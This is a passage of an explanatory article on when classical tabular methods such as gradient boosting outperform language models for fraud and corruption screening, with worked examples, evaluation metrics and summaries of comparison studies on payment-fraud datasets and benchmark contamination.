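# When classical tabular machine learning outperforms language models for public-integrity tasks

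## Public-integrity records and the models that score them

Public-integrity work aims to keep corruption, fraud and waste out of public spending. Much of it is screening, in which an auditor or prosecutor has to pick out the few contracts, claims, invoices or tax returns that deserve a person's time from among thousands or millions. Classical tabular machine learning and large language models (LLMs) can both help with this. Classical tabular methods, such as logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting, learn directly from tables of past cases. LLMs, such as Claude, GPT and Qwen, learn to predict text, and an official can ask one about a case in plain words. The older methods usually cost less to run and are easier to check. Whether they are also more accurate depends on the form of the evidence and what the language model is used for.

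The OECD's *Anti-Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026* lists wrongdoing by benefit claimants who hide an income or a partner, contractors who invoice for services they never delivered, grant recipients who misstate facts, and firms that charge value-added tax and never pass it on. It also lists false invoices and kickbacks in procurement, the buying of goods, works and services by public bodies. Governments know the losses only roughly. A British Cabinet Office review of around 50 measurements put them at between 0.5% and 5% of public bodies' spending, and the US Government Accountability Office estimated that fraud took 11% to 15% of unemployment insurance benefits during the COVID-19 pandemic.

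Most of these transactions pass through a form or a payment system before anyone suspects them, so much of the evidence is in tables. A benefits office stores each claimant's declared income and household, and a tender portal stores the deadline, bidders and prices. Each case becomes a row, and each field of the form becomes a column, or "feature" in machine learning. For procurement, *Red flags in public procurement* (Salazar, 2024), a guide from the Open Contracting Partnership, sets out the fields that matter most: the purchasing method, the buyer, every bidder and bid, the winner, the items, and the values and dates at each stage. Investigators can also join tables. According to the OECD's *How can cutting edge technologies support the global fight against corruption* (2025), enforcement agencies combine procurement data with company registers and records of who ultimately owns each firm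 to detect collusive bidding. Technical specifications, evaluation criteria and inspection reports fit less well into tables because they are usually documents.

### One contract as a row

Here is an invented record:

| Buyer | Item | Method | Days open for bids | Bids received | Estimate (€) | Award (€) | Supplier later sanctioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northvale District | Road salt | Open tender | 6 | 1 | 240,000 | 238,800 | Yes |

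A red flag is a measurable feature of a tender or contract that is associated with corruption risk. The Northvale row has at least two, because only one firm bid and firms had only six days to prepare. The single-bid flag requires two columns, the number of bids and the procurement method, because one bid means something different in an open tender than in a direct award, where the buyer approaches only one supplier. Other flags are ratios or differences. The award here was 99.5% of the buyer's own estimate, and an analyst would have to decide how close to the estimate an award must be to count as a red flag.

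These flags do not prove misconduct. Salazar distinguishes flagged conduct that is harmless, lawful but poor value, or illicit, and only an inquiry can establish which it is. The procurement chapter of the OECD's *Anti-Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026* (2026) gives innocent reasons for a single bid: few suppliers in the market, a remote location, a badly designed tender, or a buyer who did too little to attract firms. A flag can also be too common to help. Salazar reports that 60% of tenders in the Dominican Republic drew a single bid in 2023, so an auditor who followed that flag alone would still have most tenders to review.

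Agencies therefore combine flags, most simply by counting them. Korea's bid-rigging system applies an algorithm to the bid price, the number of participants and the purchasing method, and a score above a set threshold signals that more information should be collected. In a 2024 OECD survey, only 14 of 40 countries had a red-flag system, and three used AI to monitor integrity risks in procurement. The weights in a hand-made score are hard to choose. Salazar warns that weights from one country may not suit another, and a simple count gives a six-day deadline the same weight as a single bid.

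Machine learning sets the weights from past cases, which requires a label, the recorded answer that the model learns to predict. In the Northvale row, the label is the last column, and it is only a proxy for corruption. A sanction applies to a firm and may concern a different contract, while a "No" may mean only that nobody checked. Labels are also recorded late, as are some other columns. A modeller who wants to screen tenders before the award has to leave out every column that officials fill in afterwards, including the award price. A model trained on those columns can perform very well in testing but be useless for screening, because the columns are still empty at that stage.

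### How gradient boosting works

The building block is the decision tree, a sequence of if-then splits that ends in a prediction. In an example from Marton's *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), a bank first refuses applicants who already have a loan, then refuses those with a balance below 10,354.5, and approves any remaining applicant older than 26.5. Each split tests one column against one threshold. Marton argues that this suits tables, because their columns tend to have separate meanings and often relate to the outcome individually.

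A single tree is usually too crude. Gradient boosting, which Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, set out in general form, adds up many small trees and fits each to the errors that the earlier ones left behind. The update is

F_m(x) = F_(m-1)(x) + ν·h_m(x)

where x is a row, F_(m-1) is the model so far, h_m is the new tree, and ν (the learning rate) is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the new tree's contribution. Friedman's general version has a further multiplier, which equals 1 when the model minimises squared error and each leaf of the tree holds the average of its errors.

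Four invented contracts, one corrupt (label 1) and three clean (label 0), are enough to work through a round by hand. The tree may make only one split, and ν is 0.1.

| Contract | Single bidder | Short notice | Label | Start | Residual | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.25 | +0.75 | 0.275 | 0.300 |
| B | Yes | No | 0 | 0.25 | -0.25 | 0.275 | 0.250 |
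| C | No | Yes | 0 | 0.25 | -0.25 | 0.225 | 0.250 |
| D | No | No | 0 | 0.25 | -0.25 | 0.225 | 0.200 |

The starting prediction for every contract is the average label, 0.25. Subtracting it from the labels leaves residuals of +0.75 for A and -0.25 for the others. The algorithm then looks for the split that best predicts these residuals. "Single bidder" and "short notice" do equally well, so suppose it picks "single bidder". Contracts A and B go into one leaf, where the average residual is (0.75 - 0.25)/2 = +0.25. C and D go into the other, where the average is -0.25. Multiplying each average by 0.1 and adding the result to the starting prediction gives 0.275 for A and B and 0.225 for C and D.

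In the second round the residuals are +0.725, -0.275, -0.225 and -0.225. "Short notice" is now the better split, because the first tree has already used some of the information in the other column. The mean residuals in the new leaves are again +0.25 (A and C) and -0.25 (B and D), and the scores become 0.300, 0.250, 0.250 and 0.200. Contract A, the only one with both flags, has the highest score.

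If the rounds continued forever with one-split trees, the scores would settle at 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and -0.25. The last score cannot be a probability, and the model cannot capture the combined effect of the two flags. Trees with two levels of splits can capture it because they can put A in a leaf of its own. To get valid probabilities, modellers replace squared error with logistic loss. The sum of the trees then represents log-odds, which a final formula converts into a probability between 0 and 1. Each tree still fits, up to a constant, the gap between the label and the current probability. This gap, the residual, is the direction in which a small change in the prediction would reduce the loss fastest, which is what the word "gradient" refers to.

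The small learning rate requires more trees but reduces the model's error. In a simulation with 5,000 training rows, Friedman found that with ν = 1 the model did best after 15 trees, with an error 0.48 times that of a constant guess. With ν = 0.125, it needed 146 trees, and the ratio fell to 0.32. Friedman admitted that the reason for the improvement was not clear.

Three software packages dominate practical use. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, added a penalty for complicated trees. With half the squared error as the loss, a leaf's value becomes the sum of its residuals divided by (number of rows + λ). At λ = 1, the leaf holding A and B would be worth 0.5/3, or about 0.17, instead of the plain average of 0.25, so a leaf with few rows moves the score less. XGBoost also learns, at every split, which branch a row should take when the value is missing. This helps with procurement data,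 where bidders' details may be blank for most tenders. Ke, Meng and colleagues (2017), in *LightGBM*, sought to reduce the computation needed to scan every row for every possible split. Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues (2017), in *CatBoost*, addressed categories that have no natural order, such as buyer names. A common method replaces each name with the average label of that buyer's contracts, but this leaks the label, because a contract's own label is part of the average. CatBoost puts the rows in a random order and computes each row's average only from the rows before it.

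Random forests also add up trees, but each tree is trained separately on a random sample of rows. Logistic regression gives each feature one weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability. All of these models give the same row the same score every time. A person can read a logistic regression or a small tree directly, but needs a summary to understand several hundred boosted trees. Shapley values, for example, show how much each feature contributed to one prediction.

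Boosting is no longer always the best method for tabular data. *Is Boosting Still All You Need for Tabular Data?* (2026) reviews TabArena, a public benchmark, and finds that the best neural networks built for tables outperform the three boosting packages in more than half of head-to-head comparisons. Some of these networks are tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many tables and are not language models. However, the differences between the leading methods were often not statistically significant, and TabArena's largest datasets have only about 150,000 rows. The review still recommends trying boosting first on tables with more than a million rows, a size that national contract registers can reach.

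### Five jobs for a language model

A language model takes text as input, so a contract's row must first be written out as text. *TabXLLM* (2025) uses a template to turn each cell into a sentence of the form "The [feature] is [value]", then joins the sentences in column order and adds a question. The Northvale row would include "The number of bids received is 1." Asking the model for an answer at that point, without training it on the task, is called direct prompting. *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy varied with how the row was written out, and choosing the right columns helped more consistently than rescaling numbers or filling in missing values.

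Prompting with retrieved examples places a few labeled past contracts before the new one in the prompt. A search program usually picks contracts similar to the new one. The model's weights don't change, so the method can use only the examples that fit in the prompt, and its results depend heavily on which ones are selected. *EdgeLM* (2026) isolates the effect of this selection on data-cleaning tasks by keeping the model and prompt structure fixed and varying how the examples are chosen.

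Fine-tuning changes an existing language model's weights by training it further on rows written as text, together with their labels. *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* describes one such project, Tabula, which fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA model on millions of tables from the web and then tested it on 329 datasets. Because a fine-tuned model and a boosted-tree model can learn from the same labelled rows, comparing them is fairer than comparing trees trained on thousands of past cases with a language model given none.

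In the two remaining jobs, another system does the scoring. A language model can read the documents attached to a contract and extract facts missing from the table, such as whether the specification names a single brand. Each fact can then become a new column. Audit offices already treat this work as separate from scoring. The OECD's *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit*, which draws on consultations with 15 institutions, lists document processing alongside anomaly detection and predictive risk assessment. A language model can also write code. It may propose new features, such as the ratio of award to estimate, or write the whole program that trains XGBoost on the table. XGBoost then produces the final scores, and an auditor can reproduce them without the language model.

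Whether boosted trees outperform a language model may depend on the job the language model is given. Suppose XGBoost ranks Northvale's contracts better than direct prompting does. The same language model might match XGBoost by writing the code to train it, and might improve on it by extracting the brand name from the specification. A comparison means little without knowing which job the language model had and what information each method received.

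### Scores when few contracts are bad

Corruption is rare among recorded cases, which makes accuracy a misleading measure of a model's success. For example, a model might screen 10,000 contracts, 100 of them corrupt, and catch 80% of the corrupt ones while wrongly flagging 5% of the clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
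| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Accuracy, the share of all contracts that the model classifies correctly, is 94.9%. A program that flags nothing scores 99% because it is right about every clean contract, yet it finds no corruption. Accuracy of 99% on data like these therefore does not show whether a model works.

Recall is the share of corrupt contracts that the model flags, here 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 out of 575, or 13.9%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.24, and it is low when either is low. Lift is the ratio of corrupt contracts in the flagged set to the number expected in a random set of the same size. Here it is about 14, because 13.9% of flagged contracts are corrupt, compared with 1% of all contracts.

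The model is very useful to an audit team that already plans to open 575 files. If the team chose them at random, it would expect to find about six corrupt contracts, while the 575 that the model flags include 80. But treating a flag as grounds for punishment would be dangerous, because the other 495 flagged contracts are clean and the agency would be wrong about six times out of seven.

Precision also depends on how common corruption is. With the same recall and 5% false-flag rate, 10,000 contracts, 10% of them corrupt, would yield 800 correct flags and 450 false ones, a precision of 64%. Published figures often leave this out. The OECD cites research on 1.54 million Mexican contracts in which models correctly identified 88% of corrupt contracts and 94% of clean ones. If one contract in a hundred were corrupt, those rates would give 88 correct flags and 594 false ones for every 10,000 contracts,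 a precision of just under 13%.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) puts all four cells of the table into one number. Writing TP for corrupt contracts flagged, FP for clean contracts flagged, TN for clean contracts left alone and FN for corrupt contracts missed, it is

MCC = (TP × TN - FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

It runs from -1 to 1, and 0 means no better than chance. The model above scores 0.32. For the program that flags nothing, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which analysts treat as 0 by convention.

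All these measures need a cut-off between flagged and unflagged contracts, but many agencies would rather work down a ranked list until their staff run out of time. Average precision suits that use. It is the average, over all the corrupt contracts, of the precision from the top of the list down to each one. If a list of ten holds three corrupt contracts, in places 1, 3 and 6, the precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and the average is 0.72. A random ordering of a long list scores about the base rate, which for the 10,000 contracts would be 0.01. Researchers also report the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen corrupt contract ranks above a randomly chosen clean one. This does not change with the base rate, so it can be high even when the list is mostly false alarms.

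### What the labels leave out

The arithmetic so far assumed that someone knows which contracts are corrupt. Supervised learning, as in the four-contract example, uses labels for both outcomes and treats them as correct. Unsupervised learning uses no labels and searches for outliers and clusters, such as a unit price far above what other buyers paid, though an unusual contract may not be corrupt. Many integrity datasets fall in between, because investigators have confirmed some wrongdoing but nobody has certified the remaining cases as clean. Learning from such data is called positive-unlabelled learning. The unlabelled cases can include a great deal of undetected wrongdoing. According to the OECD, Australian government entities reported about AUD 105 million in external fraud losses for 2023-24, compared with an estimated AUD 5 billion to 25 billion a year lost to fraud. If enforcement caught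 every corrupt contract with the same probability c, the chance of a sanction would equal c times the chance of corruption, and a model that ranked contracts by the first would also rank them correctly by the second. Enforcement is seldom so even, and when inspectors concentrate on certain regions or small firms, the model partly learns where they looked. Its test scores also suffer, because some apparent false alarms are real cases. If 50 more corrupt contracts among the 10,000 had escaped notice and the model had flagged 40 of them, its true precision would be 120 out of 575, or 20.9%, but the precision calculated from the records would still be 13.9%.

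## Language models against boosted trees on four fraud datasets

Most direct comparisons between language models and boosted trees on this kind of record concern payment fraud. Payment data resemble procurement data in that bad cases are rare and most columns hold numbers or codes. Payment labels are usually more reliable, because cardholders tend to dispute false charges they notice, while a rigged tender may have no obvious victim to report it. Results on payments are therefore only indirect evidence about procurement.

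*Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2025) compares six language models with three models trained on tables. The experiments cover direct prompting, prompting with retrieved examples, and fine-tuning, all on the same four public datasets.

| Dataset | Contents | Rows | Columns | Fraud rate | Frauds in test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCF | Real European card payments, 2013 | 284,807 | 30 | 0.17% | about 14 |
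| CCFRAUD | Simulated card accounts | 10 million | 7 | 5.98% | about 480 |
| IEEE-CIS | Real online payments | 590,540 | 393 | 3.50% | about 280 |
| PAYSIM | Simulated mobile-money transfers | 6.4 million | 8 | 0.13% | 13 |

The researchers randomly drew 8,000 transactions from each dataset for testing and 2,000 for tuning, keeping the natural fraud rate. The remaining rows served as training data for the tabular models and as a library of past cases for the language models.

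The language models were two sizes each of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS. All are open-weight, so a bank can download and run them without sending customer data to another company. The comparison models were a random forest, XGBoost and TabM, a recent neural network built for tables. Each comparison model used every column and had 50 rounds of tuning.

The table below gives F1 scores. For the language models, the first number is for direct prompting and the second is for FinFRE-RAG, the researchers' method for supplying similar past cases.

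| Model | CCF | CCFRAUD | IEEE-CIS | PAYSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.00 → 0.31 | 0.14 → 0.48 | 0.04 → 0.62 | 0.00 → 0.11 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.01 → 0.08 | 0.12 → 0.48 | 0.08 → 0.35 | 0.00 → 0.09 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.13 → 0.59 | 0.01 → 0.59 | 0.00 → 0.71 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.12 → 0.55 | 0.03 → 0.64 | 0.00 → 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.02 → 0.24 | 0.12 → 0.51 | 0.03 → 0.61 | 0.00 → 0.17 |
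| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.01 → 0.44 | 0.14 → 0.53 | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.00 → 0.25 |
| Random forest | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| XGBoost | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| TabM | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

Direct prompting never scores above 0.14. With past cases in the prompt, the best language model on each dataset reaches 0.79, 0.59, 0.66 and 0.73. These scores are better than XGBoost's on the two simulated datasets and worse on the two real ones. No language model beats the best tabular model on any of the four.

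### Why direct prompting fails

The direct prompt contains a description of one transaction and a request for a fraud score from 1 to 5, where 4 or 5 counts as fraud. It doesn't indicate how rare fraud is. For CCF, the description lists ten values under names such as V10 and V14. These are principal components, which mix the original columns and hide what each one measured, so a human expert could do little with them either.

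Some language models flag nearly everything. On PAYSIM, four of the six have a recall of 1.00 and a precision that rounds to 0.00. A program that flagged all 8,000 transactions would also catch all 13 frauds, with a precision of 0.16% and an F1 of 0.003. On CCFRAUD, where fraud is more common, flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.11, and the language models score between 0.12 and 0.14.

On IEEE-CIS, five of the six models instead miss most of the frauds, catching only between 1% and 8%. At most 3% of the transactions they flag are fraudulent. Flagging transactions at random would do about as well, since 3.5% of all transactions in the dataset are fraudulent.

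XGBoost learned from hundreds of thousands or millions of labelled transactions, so language models may still be able to use tabular evidence despite their low scores. The scores do show that general knowledge about fraud is a poor substitute for past cases, which matters to any agency considering pasting contract records into a chatbot.

### How FinFRE-RAG supplies past cases

FinFRE-RAG works in four steps.

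1. A random forest trains on the library and ranks the columns by how useful they are for detecting fraud. The top ten stay. CCFRAUD and PAYSIM have fewer than ten columns, so they keep all of them. The program then rescales each numeric column as z = (x − μ)/σ, where μ is the column's mean and σ its standard deviation.
2. When a new transaction arrives, the program finds past cases with the same value in the most important categorical column. It adds the next categorical column, and so on, until another condition would leave no cases.
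3. Among the remaining cases it picks the 20 whose rescaled numbers are most similar to the new transaction's. The measure is cosine similarity, (a · b)/(|a||b|), which compares the directions of two lists of numbers.
4. The program writes the 20 cases as text, each followed by "It is a fraud" or "It is not a fraud", and adds the new transaction without a label. The language model returns a score from 1 to 5 and a short explanation.

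Cosine similarity ignores how far a payment is from average, which matters for fraud. Suppose a payment is 2 standard deviations above average in amount and 1 above in frequency. A past payment at 4 and 2 has a similarity of 1, the maximum, even though it is twice as unusual. A past payment at 1 and 2 scores 0.8. Tan and colleagues list other distance measures among the improvements still to try.

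Adding retrieved examples raised GPT-OSS-20B's score for one IEEE-CIS fraud from 2 to 4. The payment was for about $12, by credit card, from a Gmail address. Without examples, the model relied on a general idea of fraud and explained that small amounts and common email providers are typical of legitimate purchases. With examples, it relied on what fraud had looked like in this dataset, since most of the retrieved payments that combined Gmail, a credit card and a high value in a column called C1 were fraudulent.

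### How much the language model contributes

FinFRE-RAG relies on a classical model, a random forest, to select the columns used in its prompts. When Tan and colleagues replaced the random forest's ten columns with ten random ones on IEEE-CIS, MCC fell from 0.60 to 0.32 for Qwen3-14B, from 0.57 to 0.37 for Gemma 3-12B and from 0.59 to 0.32 for GPT-OSS-20B. The direct prompts also used the random forest's selection, so no language model in the main comparison had to find the useful columns by itself.

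The retrieval step also contributes to the language models' results. Tan and colleagues found that Gemma 3 often relied on the proportion of frauds among the 20 retrieved examples. This is easy to see on PAYSIM, where every retrieved example was a fraud for 11 of the 13 test frauds and none was for the other two. All six language models had a recall of 0.85 on this dataset, or 11 out of 13.

A nearest-neighbour classifier, one of the oldest methods in machine learning, would have caught the same 11 just by counting the labels. The comparison does not include one, so readers cannot tell how much of FinFRE-RAG's improvement comes from the language model and how much from the search.

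On PAYSIM, more elaborate reasoning made other models perform worse. Gemma 3-27B raised about six false alarms alongside its 11 correct flags, while Qwen3-14B, given the same kind of evidence, raised more than 150 false alarms. Tan and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models gave too much weight to harmless differences between near-identical cases. But on IEEE-CIS, where similar-looking payments often have different labels, the reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B did best. The language model therefore probably adds something when the labels of similar cases conflict.

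The answer format also affected performance. Gemma 3-12B's F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.26 on CCF and from 0.59 to 0.33 on IEEE-CIS when it had to answer yes or no instead of giving a score. Most other combinations of model and dataset also got worse, although Qwen3-14B improved on CCF, from 0.31 to 0.49. A tabular model produces a continuous score, and an agency can move the cut-off without running the model again. A five-point scale allows only a few cut-offs.

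### Fine-tuning on the same labels

The researchers also fine-tuned three of the language models on CCFRAUD and IEEE-CIS with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Each model went through the training data once and then answered yes or no without retrieved examples.

| Model | CCFRAUD, FinFRE-RAG | CCFRAUD, fine-tuned | IEEE-CIS, FinFRE-RAG | IEEE-CIS, fine-tuned |
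|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

On CCFRAUD, all three fine-tuned models have a higher F1 than XGBoost's 0.48, but none reaches TabM's 0.66. On IEEE-CIS, their F1 is well below XGBoost's 0.74. Their precision is fairly high, around 0.70, but they find only 28% to 41% of the frauds.

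On IEEE-CIS, the language models' prompts contained ten columns while XGBoost had all 393, so the result doesn't cleanly compare the two kinds of model. CCFRAUD is a fairer comparison because both had all seven columns, and the fine-tuned models did comparatively well there.

### How far to trust the rankings

CCF and PAYSIM contain too few test frauds to show which model is better when scores are close. On CCF, the reported precision and recall imply that XGBoost caught 12 of 14 frauds with one false alarm, while Gemma 3-27B caught 11 with three false alarms. One fraud and two false alarms therefore account for the difference in F1 between 0.89 and 0.79. On PAYSIM, Gemma 3-27B has the higher F1 because it raised about six false alarms to XGBoost's ten, although XGBoost caught one more fraud.

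IEEE-CIS gives firmer evidence because it has real transactions, many columns and about 280 frauds in its test set. XGBoost caught 82% of the frauds and GPT-OSS-120B caught 68%, a difference of about 40 frauds. XGBoost's precision was also slightly higher.

XGBoost's poor score on CCFRAUD may reflect its cut-off more than its ability to rank transactions. In training, the researchers weighted each fraud by the ratio of legitimate to fraudulent payments, which is about 16 for CCFRAUD. With that weight and the usual cut-off of 0.5, XGBoost flags any payment whose true chance of fraud exceeds 1/(1 + 16), or about 6%, which is roughly the average risk. It therefore caught 92% of the frauds with a precision of 0.32, while Gemma 3-12B caught 59% with a precision of 0.60. On the test set, XGBoost caught roughly 160 more frauds than Gemma and raised about 750 more false alarms.

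The settings listed for TabM include no such weight, so its advantage over XGBoost may also come partly from cut-offs. Average precision would have measured ranking independently of the cut-off, but the comparison does not report it. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem on IEEE-CIS in *SAGE*. Their first model, with a fraud weight of 27.58 and a cut-off of 0.5, had an F1 of 0.49. The F1 rose to 0.69 with a weight of 15, a cut-off of 0.55, deeper trees and some new columns.

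PAYSIM's balance columns leak information about the label, and Tan and colleagues advise readers to put more weight on the other three datasets. Their random split also lets the library include payments made after the one being tested, which a real screening system could never have.

Anonymisation puts the language models at a disadvantage because column names such as C13 and V14 remove most of the meaning they could use. *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used online orders that still had email addresses, delivery details and product descriptions. In one example, the trained model detected that an email address had already appeared on three cancelled orders for the same amount, all made with a different card. Procurement records often keep such text, so results on the four datasets may understate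 what a language model could do with procurement data.

Speed and cost favour the tabular models. With retrieved examples, Gemma 3 took 1.2 to 1.6 seconds per transaction and Qwen3-Next-80B took 13 to 20, not counting the search for similar cases. Tan and colleagues did not measure the cost or the speed under realistic traffic. At 1.4 seconds each, one machine would take 16 days to process a million contracts one at a time. An audit office could accept that delay or use more machines, but a card network could not. *PersonaAgent* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Visa that uses language models only to design its features. Its scoring step uses no language model and processes 1,000 transactions in one to two milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

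In a paper that appeared at a major computational linguistics conference in July 2026, Tan and colleagues conclude that their language models "still lag behind specialized classifiers" and recommend using them to assist fraud analysts. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) reviews recent work and finds that most fraud papers also use language models selectively or in a supporting role.

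### Frontier models on private payment data

All six language models in that comparison were open-weight, and much stronger closed models were available by late 2026. Two studies from payment companies tested such models, but both used private data that outsiders cannot check.

*SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) compares language models with a tuned CatBoost model on 16,140 payments from a live stream, 813 of them fraudulent. The CatBoost model used more than 100 columns, including summaries of each user's past behaviour. The table shows how many F1 points each language model scored above or below CatBoost.

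| Model | Current payment only | With user's recent history | Newer release, with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −13.7 | −6.4 | −12.5 (GPT-5.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −15.0 | −1.8 | −7.3 (Opus 5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −17.5 | +1.8 | −15.0 (Sonnet 5) |

All three models clearly lost to boosted trees when given only the payment being judged, as the open-weight models did. Adding up to 15 of the user's earlier payments closed most of the gap. Newer releases did worse. For GPT-5.6, at least, this was mainly because it flagged fewer payments as fraud. Its precision was close to CatBoost's, but its recall was 18 points lower.

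Much of the improvement comes from the history itself. A small neural network for sequences, trained on labelled payments and given up to ten earlier ones, finished 1.4 points above CatBoost, almost level with Sonnet 4.6. Unlike the network, Sonnet needed no labels, which helped when a new kind of attack produced a coordinated burst of 206 frauds in one week. Sonnet's recall on them was 38 points higher than CatBoost's. Monthly retraining improved CatBoost by only 9 points because the labels for the new attack had not yet arrived.

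The full SR-Fraud system, which adds rules proposed by a language model, beat the original CatBoost by 8.0 points when it used Sonnet 4.6. Its 3.8-point lead over the retrained CatBoost was not statistically significant. The sample contained every confirmed fraud but only some of the legitimate payments, so the F1 scores would differ on live traffic. Each Sonnet call cost about 1.8 cents, or $18,000 for a million records.

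In the second study, *VRLLM*, Dou, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave 10,000 Visa transactions, without examples, to some of the newest models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4) and several older ones. The models had to find a rare class of transaction. Visa does not disclose what the class is, so it may not strictly be fraud. Visa allows only a small, fixed share of ordinary transactions to be flagged, and at that limit every frontier model had a recall of zero.

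The language models' scores were still informative. GPT-6 Astra gave the rare class an average score of 0.26 and other transactions 0.09, and the ranking improved with each generation of models. The models fell short at the very top of the ranking, where a strict limit on false alarms allows few mistakes. GPT-6 Astra used only 266 different scores for the 10,000 transactions, which makes it harder to separate the most suspicious cases.

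Fine-tuning gave a very different result. Dou and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, on billions of labelled transactions written as text, then compared it with other models trained on the same data by testing them all on later transactions.

| Model | Recall at Visa's false-alarm limit | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 6.5% | 12.7% |
| LightGBM | 8.1% | 13.1% |
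| Visa's own deep-learning model | 37.5% | 35.2% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B | 38.3% | 35.3% |
| Average of the last two | 45.9% | 38.7% |

This is the clearest case of a language model beating boosted trees at scoring rows, and it shows that trees do not always win on tables. But the trees were handicapped by how the researchers encoded the data's more than 50 million merchant names. The researchers gave the names to the trees as arbitrary numbers, and XGBoost treated the order of those numbers as meaningful. They did not try label averages, the remedy that CatBoost uses. The language model read the names as text, and its performance dropped considerably when the researchers replaced them with meaningless identifiers.

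Supplier names and item descriptions could play a similar role in procurement, but few agencies have billions of labelled rows. Visa's own model, which is not a language model, also scored within a point of the language model.

A frontier model can also write the code that trains a tabular classifier instead of scoring rows itself. In *SAGE*, Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write this code and repeatedly improve it. The classifiers reached F1 scores of 0.87 on CCF, 0.78 on IEEE-CIS and 0.997 on PAYSIM, though the leaking columns inflate the PAYSIM score. Three human data scientists averaged 0.86, 0.78 and 0.88 on the same splits. When Opus 4.7 had only one attempt at the code, the scores were 0.83, 0.33 and 0.50, so much of the final score on IEEE-CIS and PAYSIM came from testing and revising the code.

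## Why a language model gets worse as columns are added

The language models in the IEEE-CIS fraud comparison received only ten of the 393 columns, but more columns might not have helped them. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) found that the language model became less accurate as they added columns, while eight classical methods stayed level or improved.

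Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude Opus 4.6 a whole small table in one message, with the training rows, their labels and the test rows as CSV files (plain text with commas between values). They asked it to label every test row without running code or using other tools. The classical methods were logistic regression, a random forest, two forms of boosting, a Gaussian process and three versions of nearest neighbours. They split each table into training and test rows in 25 different ways.

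To compare tables of different difficulty, the researchers rescaled accuracy:

score = (accuracy − majority accuracy) / (best classical accuracy − majority accuracy)

Majority accuracy is the accuracy of always predicting the most common label. If majority accuracy is 60%, the best classical method reaches 90%, and the language model reaches 66%, then the language model scores 0.2, because it gains 6 points over majority accuracy while the classical method gains 30. On the unaltered tables, Claude averaged 0.42.

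### Checking for memorised tables

Most of the tables came from a public repository that textbooks and tutorials have copied for decades, so Claude's training text probably contained many of the answers. Garnelo and Czarnecki tested for this by removing every row of one class from the training data and testing only on those rows. With the Iris table, for example, the training data would cover two species of flower and the test only the third. A method that learns only from the supplied rows must score zero, because the right label never appears in them, and all eight classical methods did. Claude labelled almost all the missing rows correctly on Iris and on a breast cancer table, and many of them on tables about wine and banknotes.

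The researchers dropped those four tables and another four on which no classical method did better than always guessing the most common class. That left 11 of the original 19. Nine contain real data, with 195 to 690 rows and 4 to 60 columns, and two are synthetic.

The test may overstate memorisation, because a language model given only labels 0 and 2 in the training data could guess that unfamiliar rows belong to class 1. If Claude did this, the researchers discarded some real successes, perhaps including the breast cancer table, which has 30 columns.

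In *Elephants Never Forget* (2024), Bordt, Nori and colleagues found that GPT-4 could reproduce the entire Iris and Wine tables. When they altered names and unimportant digits in a table of Titanic passengers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 96% to 82%. Similar changes made no difference on tables released after the model was trained.

A model may also benefit from earlier exposure to a table that it cannot recite. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, hid a fifth of the columns in each row and asked language models to choose the missing values from five options. They found signs of earlier exposure on four of eight public tables, including Adult, a census table from which none of the models they checked could reproduce a row. The signs were generally stronger in larger models, so a public benchmark can exaggerate the benefit of model size.

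Contamination also affected Tabula, the fine-tuned LLaMA model described earlier. Gorla and Puduppully (2026) retested it on 165 datasets in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* and found that some of its best results were on test data that had appeared in its training data. Its median improvement over always guessing the most common category was only 2.5 percentage points on yes-or-no tasks and slightly negative on tasks with several categories.

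An agency that tests a language model on old contracts runs the same risk. Sanctions lists and reports of corruption trials are public, so a model may recognise a supplier's name and only appear to detect corruption from the bids. A safer test would use contracts whose outcomes became public after the model's training ended.

### Five possible causes

Garnelo and Czarnecki tested five explanations for Claude's low scores.

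| Possible cause | Test | Result for Claude |
|---|---|---|
| The classes overlap | Move the classes apart in five steps | Small improvement, to about 0.4 |
| CSV hides the columns | Add a column containing the answers | Near-perfect copying, even among 60 columns |
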